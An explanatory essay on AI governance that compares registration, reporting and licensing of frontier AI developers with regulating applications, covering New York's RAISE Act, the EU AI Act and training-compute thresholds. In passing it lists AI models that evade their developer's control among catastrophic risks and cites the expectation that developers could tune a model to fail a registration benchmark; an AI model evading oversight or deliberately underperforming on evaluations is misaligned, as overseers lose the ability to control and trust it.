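# Registering and reporting powerful AI models, and the case for regulating applications instead

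## How AI models are built and used, and where the law can attach

An artificial intelligence model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. The largest models now underlie most of the chatbots, coding assistants and image generators that the public uses. A few companies train these models, many others build products on them, and the people who use the products often do not know whose model they are using. A government that wants to regulate AI has to decide which of these parties to regulate. Some governments now require the companies that train the most powerful models to register with an authority or report to one. Much of the technology industry has argued that the law should regulate what people do with AI and not the building of models.

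US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) object that the press calls all these bills "AI legislation", and they sort the field by actor, from chip makers to end users. Of their seven actors, the two that matter most to the dispute over registration are the developer, who trains a model, and the deployer, who puts a system built on it to use.

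### From training run to finished product

Training adjusts a very long list of numbers. New York's law on powerful models, the RAISE Act, calls each number a model weight, which the text on the New York State Senate site defines as a parameter that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The basic training exercise for a language model is guessing the next word in a passage. Software compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the weights to make the real word slightly more likely. Repeating this over a large part of the internet takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Engineers measure the total, called training compute, in FLOP (one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers). Most laws on powerful models use training compute to determine which models they cover.

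A large training run is hard to hide. It needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power, and outsiders can spot some of these sites on satellite images, as Curl and Rozenshtein note. Many developers rent the machines from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These cloud providers charge by use, so they keep precise records of chip-hours and energy. A provider may therefore know that a very large run has taken place without knowing what it produced.

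Training produces a foundation model. Under the New York definition, this is a model that the developer trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for the same thing (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

In ordinary usage, a frontier model is a foundation model among the most capable of its time. Bommasani and colleagues gave eight examples from March 2025, including models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. Fourteen months later, Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven, all of them newer. A company cannot easily tell from a phrase like "most capable of its time" whether a statute covers it. California and New York instead set a threshold of more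 than 10^26 operations in training. The ordinary and legal meanings can differ. Sexton cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only a handful of models had passed that threshold by mid-2025.

The first training run seldom produces a model that a company could sell, so the developer trains it further. This can mean training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset (fine-tuning) or rewarding outputs that score well with human raters or automatic tests (reinforcement learning). New York counts the computing operations used in this later training toward its threshold.

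Next, the developer uses the model internally, often before any outsider has seen it. Staff may use it to write software or to help build its successor. According to Sexton, AI systems wrote nearly all the code of two recent products, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. New York defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so internal use does not count. Neither does lending the model to outside testers for evaluation. The legislators therefore added a separate requirement that the largest developers regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

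Developers release models in two main ways. A developer that offers its model as an online service keeps the weights on machines it controls, so it can log customers' requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, which is then called an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. Some releases are more restricted than either. Sexton reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave their models with the strongest hacking skills only to selected organisations, so that these could fix security holes first.

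Another firm, the deployer, may then build the model into a product. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of Cursor, a program in which software engineers write code with a model's help. The deployer writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to data and tools, and decides whether to add safeguards and who gets access. Some products also let the model operate a computer by itself, through software that engineers call a harness. A harness such as the open-source OpenClaw can run on frontier models or weaker ones. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains its GPT models and sells ChatGPT. Buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself make a business a regulated developer in New York, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

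The last stage is use, when a loan officer reads and signs a model's recommendation, a patient asks a chatbot about a symptom, or a fraudster asks for a convincing letter. Most of the harms that reach courts and newspapers become visible at this stage.

### Five places for a legal duty

A legislature can impose a duty at five points on this path, and different parties hold the relevant information at each point.

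| Point | Who would bear the duty | Who knows what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Developer or cloud provider | The developer knows the data, the purpose and the planned size; the cloud provider knows the chip-hours and energy | A licence for runs above a set size, which some researchers have proposed |
| Model | Developer | The developer knows the test results and the weaknesses it found | New York's transparency report at release |
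| Company | Developer, as a firm | The firm knows its unreleased models, internal use, security and incidents | New York's register |
| Finished system | Deployer | The deployer knows the safeguards, the customers and the error rate in practice | US crash reports for autonomous vehicles |
| Use | The person or organisation using the system | The user knows the purpose; shops, couriers and social networks hold records of what followed | The US ban on distributing intimate images without consent |

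A duty on the training run has the advantage of applying early, but it applies before anyone has measured what the model can do. Sexton calls the new abilities of frontier models unpredictable. The law therefore has to use the size of the run as a proxy for danger. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers this stage by including anyone who has started training and intends to pass the compute threshold.

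Once the model exists, its developer knows more about it than anyone else, and outsiders know only what the developer chooses to publish. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" across the industry about how companies acquire data, how they handle safety and security, what they test before release, and what happens downstream. Developers may not know what happens downstream either, especially when they have published the weights.

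Some legal scholars prefer to regulate the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in 2025, in work cited by Curl and Rozenshtein, and called it "entity-based regulation". Guarding the weights against theft and supervising internal use involve the whole firm, so a rule tied to one model's release date would suit them badly. Actual statutes combine rules for models with rules for companies. In New York, the size of a training run determines whether a model is covered, and a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as a large frontier developer. Some of the duties then apply to each release and others to the firm.

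Rules on finished systems can also cover software unrelated to frontier models. American judges have for years consulted COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk for sentencing, and no compute threshold would cover it. The deployer of such a system uses it in one known setting, so a regulator can set a maximum error rate and check the results against it. Only users can be sure what they intend to do with a system.

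Even for a single harm, the best point for the law to attach is not obvious. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a patient who relies on false medical advice from a chatbot. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that carried the text could have labelled it, and the patient could have checked the advice. Law and economics scholars would put the burden on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein think this principle would place it on developers and deployers when a model fails unpredictably and on the user when the misuse is deliberate, though they expect reasonable people to disagree about particular cases.

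### The two proposals

The idea of licensing large models entered American politics at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told senators to consider a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above some level of sophistication (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also wanted companies to test models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

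Senator Kennedy raised the rival idea at the same hearing when he asked Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, whether Congress should first pass a law that permits some uses of AI and forbids others. According to the exchange HygoNews reprinted, she replied that lawmakers needed to define the highest-risk uses. Altman's position had changed by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate with executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave and they urged a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described this as a notable shift for some of them.

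Supporters of registration and reporting argue that public authorities don't know the results of the tests developers run on their models. A few companies train models that might give expert-level help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's control. New York's RAISE Act lists all three as catastrophic risks, and legislators wrote in the bill that some developers were not volunteering enough information. Products built on a flawed model can also inherit the flaw. With a register, officials would know who is building these models and whom to contact. From reports, they would learn what the companies have found and when something has gone wrong. Officials can require both without deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and his co-authors asked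 regulators to require registration of key information about frontier systems, along with incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Supporters of regulating applications argue that the same model can summarise a patient's notes or draft a phishing email, so the harm lies in what someone does with the output. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that "AI safety is not a model property". Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, argued in 2024 against a California bill on large models, saying that lawmakers should regulate the applications of a general-purpose technology rather than the technology itself. On this view, a rule for hiring software or diagnostic tools can specify an outcome, and an inspector can check whether it was achieved. The agencies that oversee medicines, cars and securities already have the staff and often the legal powers to enforce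 such rules. Restrictions on model development fall on medical research as heavily as on weapons work, because nobody can tell the two apart at that stage.

A government can regulate both AI developers and applications, and several do. New York will apply the RAISE Act alongside a law requiring operators of AI companions to remind users that they are talking to a bot, and another, signed in October 2026, on chatbots and minors (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The EU's AI Act bans certain uses and puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Some individuals' views also draw on both approaches. Ng, who dismisses the risk of human extinction from AI as "sensationalist", told the Senate in December 2023 that Congress should mandate transparency from large platforms. Sexton wants rules for frontier models but warns that they will miss both agentic products and the misuse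 of weaker models. People still disagree about whether duties on developers add enough to justify the burden once a country has good rules on applications, and about how anyone outside the company would learn of a danger that appears before there is an application to inspect.

### Chronology

- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery and Gary Marcus testify before the US Senate subcommittee.
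- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047 and commissions an expert report.
- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 8 May 2025: Altman testifies before the Senate Commerce Committee.
- 17 June 2025: The California working group publishes its report.
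- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amendments to the RAISE Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) records.
- 10 November 2026: New York opens its registration portal, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).
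- 1 January 2027: The RAISE Act takes effect, and New York's deadline for registration falls on the same day.

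## What registration, notification, reporting and licensing each require

In 2023 Sam Altman asked senators for "licensing or registration requirements", two duties that give a government very different powers. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that regulators do not clearly separate the two, and that some schemes called "registration" work like licensing. It is safer to ask what a company must hand over, when, and whether the authority can refuse than to rely on the name.

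| Duty | What the company hands over | When | Can the authority refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration: entering a company, model or system on an official list | Set particulars, such as names, owners and contacts | Usually before the activity starts, with later updates | No, though it can insist on a complete and truthful filing |
| Notification: telling an authority once that a model or company has passed a threshold, or will pass it | The fact itself and a few details | Around the time of crossing | No |
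| Reporting: sending an authority information on a continuing basis | Risk assessments, test results, accounts of incidents | At fixed intervals or after an event | No |
| Licensing: a ban on an activity until an authority permits it | Whatever the authority needs to judge the application | Before the activity, followed by a wait for the decision | Yes |

All four duties are owed to an authority, which may keep what it learns confidential. A duty to publish, such as New York's transparency report requirement, is separate because it informs the public.

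Laws often combine several of these duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the federal government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), developers whose models also had dual-use capabilities then had to report on planned training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave). No model met the threshold when the paper was written.

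Guha and colleagues use older American laws to show how much force a filing requirement can have. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a person who agrees to act for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days and before starting work. A wilful violation can bring five years in prison. Registered agents also have a reporting duty and must send the department copies of the material they distribute within 48 hours. Makers of medical devices must register with the Food and Drug Administration before they sell anything, and must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Riskier devices also need the agency's approval before sale. The Environmental Protection Agency calls its pesticide scheme registration, but it is in substance licensing, because the agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it.

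Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing for AI in a 2023 framework. An independent oversight body would have licensed companies that wanted to deploy "sophisticated general-purpose" models or models for high-risk situations. Applicants would have had to register their models, maintain risk management and pre-deployment testing programmes, report incidents and accept audits.

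An agency that can refuse a licence needs a standard for doing so. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of the article by Guha and colleagues, warns that a licensing scheme would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria or tests, which would take months or years to set up. McKernon and colleagues are much more supportive of regulation, but they also advise against licensing for now. They think it works in mature industries, where people understand what reduces the risk, and they considered AI safety tests too immature in 2024. Licensing also draws free-speech objections. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, the order expressly forbids reading it as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

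### The argument for a register

Two months after Altman's testimony, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed a confidential government register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They wanted the threshold set slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then the most capable model from OpenAI, which Hadfield had advised since 2018. An existing department such as Commerce or Energy could keep the register. Developers would submit descriptions of their models, but not the weights or training data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, and a developer whose filing was inadequate or deceptive would at least lose its registration.

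McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, proposed a fuller design in 2024. Developers would file before deployment and confirm or correct their entries twice a year. They could group similar models into families and maintain entries for only the most capable. A company that failed to comply would pay a percentage of its turnover. Businesses using a frontier model would have to check that its developer had registered it.

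Both proposals start from the fact that developers know things governments do not. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues wrote, policymakers knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose, and the companies themselves could only guess what their competitors were building. They did not accuse the companies of carelessness. They objected that decisions with such large consequences should not rest solely with executives who answer to shareholders. Their register would have collected each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. McKernon and colleagues would add:

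- the computing power used in training, retraining and post-training,
- the amount, type and provenance of the training data,
- a high-level description of the architecture and the hardware,
- whether the model is open-source,
- the security standards that protect its key components,
- the developer's test methods and results,
- the model's functions and how the developer monitors it after release.

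Guha and colleagues accept that a register can narrow the information gap, but they doubt that this is worth much by itself. A register costs money to run and enforce, and in their view its benefit is clearest when officials can link the information to a decision they have to make. Their example is biological weapons. A list of chatbots does little to stop people learning how to make a pathogen, since a search engine or a library can supply relevant information too, so officials might do better to restrict the laboratory materials. They were comparing Wikipedia with ChatGPT as it then was, so the comparison is little guide to how much the models of 2026 would help an attacker. Asking what a model adds to existing sources is still a sound method, and New York's legislators adopted something close to it. The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public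 in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

Supporters of a register can reply that officials often cannot name the decision in advance. A department that has never seen a developer's test results cannot easily say which of them should prompt action. Hadfield and colleagues expected that running a register would build up a group of civil servants who understand the technology, and they saw this as a benefit in itself. McKernon and colleagues partly address the critics' concern by recommending that a register leave out any field without a clear link to a governance goal. They also name decisions a register could support, including mandatory outside evaluations, audits, licensing, and even compulsory off-switches for very capable models. They insist that the register is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but opponents of those measures may not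 be reassured, because the list gives officials a ready set of next steps.

The agency that keeps a register may also be unable to verify the information in it. Some of a developer's claims can be checked only through an in-depth audit, and the agency may have neither the staff nor the authority to conduct one. Guha and colleagues add that much of what is known about foundation models comes from independent researchers and open projects. If registration slowed their work, officials could end up knowing less.

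### Finding the developers

Supporters also argue that a government cannot inspect or warn a developer it has not identified. When companies register, they already have to name an agent, so that anyone with a claim against them, including the state, knows where to deliver legal papers. McKernon and colleagues want the same for models, partly so that officials in different countries can reach the right people quickly in an emergency.

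Guha and colleagues give a good practical argument for registration. Suppose an agency receives reports of dangerous behaviour from three hospitals. Without a common system of names, its staff may not be able to tell whether the reports concern the same model, whether that model is still in use, or which developer to call. A register would give them this information. Guha and colleagues also cite research that found hedge funds misreported less after registration requirements came in. This suggests that registering can change how a firm behaves, though hedge funds report financial results that auditors know how to check, while AI developers report on tests that are still changing.

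A register may not reveal any developers that officials don't already know about, since the largest are household names. Hadfield and colleagues expected that most if not all of the developers who complied would mean no harm, and that failure to comply would expose the others. But because a register lists only the companies that chose to file, officials would need another source of information about who is training large models, such as cloud providers' records, to identify those that did not.

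A register's threshold also goes out of date. One set near GPT-4 in 2023 would now cover many models well behind the frontier. McKernon and colleagues set theirs just above every model then deployed, so the register would have started empty and grown afterwards. Guha and colleagues worry about models that stay below the threshold. Better training methods can give a small model abilities that once required a large one, and a developer or user can improve a model after release by fine-tuning it, prompting it differently or connecting it to tools. An agency might correctly decide that a model doesn't belong on the register, then learn months later that a new technique has made it qualify.

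Some companies will also design products to fall just outside a rule's threshold. After the United States banned exports to China of chips above a set performance level, Nvidia made slower chips that fell just below the limit. Guha and colleagues expect similar behaviour from AI developers, who could, for example, adjust a model so that it fails a benchmark used to decide which models must be registered. They concede that evasion is sometimes harmless, as when a company avoids registration by not building a dangerous model, which is what the rule is meant to achieve.

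### What a filing costs

The last part of the argument is that registration costs developers little. Hadfield and colleagues promised a process that responsible companies could complete easily. McKernon and colleagues want developers to report mostly information they already have. The paperwork is small for a company that spends heavily on a training run, and most of the costs that worry critics don't come from registration.

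Enforcement is one problem for a register. American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, and a sponsor that reports late can incur penalties of thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study of a sample of trials in which almost 55% violated the reporting rules. Officials had still not punished anyone. This is probably the most useful evidence in the debate over registers, because it concerns a working register with stiff penalties in law. An AI register would have far fewer filers, so officials could follow up with each of them by telephone, but only if the criteria for registration were tight. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already held more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote, and a rule that covered even a small share of them could overwhelm a small office.

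McKernon and colleagues, who favour a register, acknowledge that filings can also leak. Details of a model's design and training data are commercially valuable, and a description of training techniques could help someone less interested in safety to build a similar model. A government that gathers such descriptions from every leading developer creates a single target for thieves. Hadfield and colleagues wanted a highly secure register for this reason, and they objected to a draft of the EU's AI Act that would have put details of foundation models in a public database. Adding information to a register makes it more useful to officials but also makes a breach more damaging. New York's legislators dealt with this by putting very little information in their register.

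### New York's register

The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to file a disclosure statement with New York State. A company based elsewhere must file if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state. The Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research, which partly addresses the concern about burdening researchers.

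Section 1428 of the General Business Law, which stands on the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) page, sets out the particulars. The developer must give:

- its identity and every name under which it does business,
- its principal address and the address of each office in New York,
- its owners,
- a first, second and third contact who will answer official inquiries.

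The rule on owners is stricter for private companies. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the filing must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or held one in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so many public companies will have nobody to list. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

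As the statute stands, the list covers who a company is, who owns it and whom to call. It has no field for what a model can do. It also has none for size, training data, test results or security, which Hadfield and colleagues gave as the reasons for having a register. The state may add fields, since section 1428 requires the statement to contain all the information the responsible office asks for.

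It is therefore a register of companies. A developer with five frontier models files once, and releasing a sixth does not by itself require a new statement. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating companies, and this register fits their argument. The developer publishes details of individual models in the transparency report on its own website. The report includes the release date, intended uses and restrictions and, for the largest developers, a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments.

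The state receives the sensitive material through the Act's reporting duties. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must send the state summaries of risk from internal use every quarter, unless they agree another schedule with it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* text exempts both kinds of report from the state's public-records law and allows only authorised staff to see the internal-use summaries. The state will publish the list of companies that have filed, without their contacts. Theft of the register would reveal who owns the companies and their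 contacts' telephone numbers, but theft of the internal-use summaries would be much more damaging.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not have to register. The state's first contact with such a company could therefore be a report that something has gone badly wrong, which is the situation a register is supposed to prevent.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body within the Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme. Governor Hochul appointed its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the Act in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Staff elsewhere in the department with expertise in cybersecurity and AI also help DIGIT, which must review every incident report that a developer sends. A new centre at Binghamton University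 will evaluate advanced systems independently and help review companies' safety frameworks. Infobae reported that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. If it hires people who can run their own tests, New York will partly answer the complaint that registrars cannot check what developers tell them.

The large frontier developers pay the cost of administering the Act, which the department divides among them in pro rata shares, though section 1428 gives no formula. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* put the state's budget for carrying out the Act at $10.4 million. If eight companies split that sum equally, each would pay $1.3 million, or about a quarter of one per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule could cover. Because the fee covers the cost of the whole Act, it may well exceed the cost of preparing the statement.

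The portal opened on 10 November 2026, giving companies just over seven weeks before the deadline of 1 January 2027. From the deadline, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT may fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, and may also collect any unpaid share. A company that failed to file for a full year could owe $365,000 in daily fines, a trivial amount for a firm of this size. The daily fine is also lower than the daily penalties that officials declined to collect from clinical trial sponsors.

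The state attorney general has a larger penalty available, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, against a large developer that fails to transmit a document the Act requires, among other failures. This wording may cover a missing disclosure statement, but The National Law Review treats the two kinds of penalty as distinct. A spokesperson declined to tell reporters how the state would act against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers. The clause on daily fines is also open to dispute because it refers to a "large frontier model", a term that the Act's definitions do not include.

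### Whether a duty to file first is a licence

The New York rule resembles licensing because it forbids a company to operate until it has dealt with a state office. It also covers development, so on its face a company without a current filing may not train a frontier model in the state. But to comply, the company only has to have a statement "filed" and pay its share. It does not have to wait for DIGIT to accept the statement, and section 1428 does not let the office refuse a statement, or suspend or withdraw a registration, because it thinks a model is too dangerous. A company that never files breaks the law and owes money, but the section does not provide for an order to stop work.

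Judged by whether the office can refuse a filing, the RAISE Act's requirement is registration, and it resembles the rule for foreign agents more than the rule for vaccines. DIGIT has some room to make it stricter. It decides the form of the statement and can ask for more information, and the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the Act gives the new office rulemaking authority. DIGIT could delay a company in practice by repeatedly demanding more documents, but it would still need a legal basis to reject a complete and truthful filing.

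Hadfield and colleagues' 2023 proposal would have given officials more power than New York's law does, although they presented it as a lighter first step than licensing. It would have banned the use of unregistered models, so an official who removed a model from the register would have made it unlawful for every customer to keep using it. The grounds they described for removal were inadequate or deceptive disclosures, so officials could not have removed a dangerous model that its developer had described honestly. Even so, a developer whose whole business could stop over a disputed filing would probably treat the registrar much as it would a licensing authority.

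### Registers of applications

A register does not have to list models or the companies that train them. New York City had one for government software years before the state passed the RAISE Act. A 2019 mayoral order required city agencies to list the algorithmic tools that supported their decisions and materially affected the public. Each entry gave the agency, the tool's name and purpose, and the date it came into use. McKernon and colleagues call it the first significant model registry, although tools were listed because agencies used them.

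The EU's AI Act similarly provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. A system counts as high-risk because of where people use it, for example in critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement or migration, regardless of its size. A small program that ranks school applicants could qualify, while a far larger model that writes poems would not. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a contact directory. The Act sets its demanding rules on risk assessment, training data, activity logs and security elsewhere. New York's register also collects little information, but it covers developers based on their size rather than systems based on their use.

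A register of applications doesn't require a compute threshold, but officials have to decide what counts as AI. Hospitals have long used software to support clinical decisions, and Guha and colleagues see no sharp line between these tools and newer ones. A broad definition would fill the register with harmless programs. Guha and colleagues add that a burdensome register could discourage hospitals and benefits agencies from adopting AI that would help the people they serve.

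In China, whether a provider must file depends on its service's possible influence on the public. The government's rules, announced in 2021 and extended in 2022 and 2023, cover algorithms that generate content and algorithms with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". McKernon and colleagues report that the provider had to file its name, the field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. They judge that the rules' main purpose is to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion and prevent social disruption. A developer that trained a very powerful model but used it only internally would have no public service to file.

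On paper, China lets a provider send in a form after release, which is about as far from licensing as registration can get. In practice, the filing for generative AI services offered to the public resembles an approval, because providers generally wait for the regulator to accept it before they open the service to everyone. This lets Chinese officials hold back a chatbot. New York forbids a company to operate before it files, but gives the office that receives the filing no stated power to reject it.

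## Training compute as a threshold

Before a company can register or report, it has to know whether the duty applies to it. In the EU and several US states this depends mainly on training compute. For a language model, a single multiplication gives a good estimate of it:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. A token is a word or part of a word.

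The 6 comes from counting the operations that training performs on each parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The training software then works backwards from the error in the prediction, using two operations per parameter to pass the error to earlier layers and two more to calculate how the parameter should change. The estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the passage, but this is a small part of the total in large models.

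Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about 38% of the American threshold of 10^26.

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means that it uses every parameter for every token. Many newer models send each token through only a few of their parts. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Each training token therefore takes about 294 billion operations, and the model passes 10^25 only after about 34 trillion tokens. Using all 1.05 trillion parameters in the formula would wrongly put that point at 1.6 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula with total parameters,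 but only for dense models. For other designs, the Commission's general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, which counts only the active parameters.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s, which have a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips averaged half that speed, training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 20,000 H100s almost four months.

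### The numbers in law

| Training compute | Where the line applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP | EU (the Commission's guidelines) | The Commission will normally treat the model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU (AI Act) | The law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk |
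| More than 10^26 operations | California, New York and Illinois | The model counts as a frontier model |

In the AI Act, systemic risk means large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The American states combine the compute threshold with the $500 million revenue threshold. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also uses the 10^26 threshold.

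The American threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the general threshold.

The tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds reflects a choice about which models to cover. Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that the American threshold of 10^26 covered only models beyond the frontier of the time, whose abilities nobody had yet seen. The EU's threshold of 10^25 also covered models already in use, such as GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

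The Commission has explained its lowest threshold in more detail. A recital of the AI Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size and found that training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It changed the number it had proposed in its public consultation because several of the examples used to support it were research models from universities and non-profit groups.

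The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

### Counting later training

The formula covers pre-training, the large first run that gives a model its general abilities. The EU, like New York, adds later training to the total. The Commission's general rule is that a company should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data.

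If a developer has a model write 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the threshold, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. A developer that builds a model by merging the weights of older ones has to add the compute that went into those. Developers may leave out evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments that their staff only learned from. They may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate.

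Reinforcement learning falls under the general rule. The compute used to generate the model's many attempts at a task probably counts, since the attempts resemble the discarded samples in the Commission's example, but the compute used to train the separate models that score them does not.

The Commission treats everything a company does to its own model after pre-training begins as part of the life of one model, so the compute adds up and a model can start below the threshold and cross it later. If another firm modifies the model, that firm takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so the modification alone would have to exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which is far more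 compute than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. Scaling laws, the research findings that link compute to performance, describe pre-training and don't cover fine-tuning. In 2024 fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and measuring it afresh each time would be tedious. These reasons were good in 2024 but have weakened since, because developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning, and a count that ignored it would miss much of what makes the newest models capable. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute.

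No method measures training compute exactly. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Few models will fall this close to the threshold, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold each year.

### Why legislators chose compute

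A compute threshold is less direct than one based on what a model can do, but developers know the compute earlier, because they have to reserve the chips and the money before starting a run of this size. Belfield points out that they often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it, and by then a thief may have copied it. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25.

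Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of using training compute as a threshold. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can in turn do more damage, because criminals get more help from them and more people depend on them. Each of these relationships is imprecise. Loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears quite suddenly, and the danger from an ability depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

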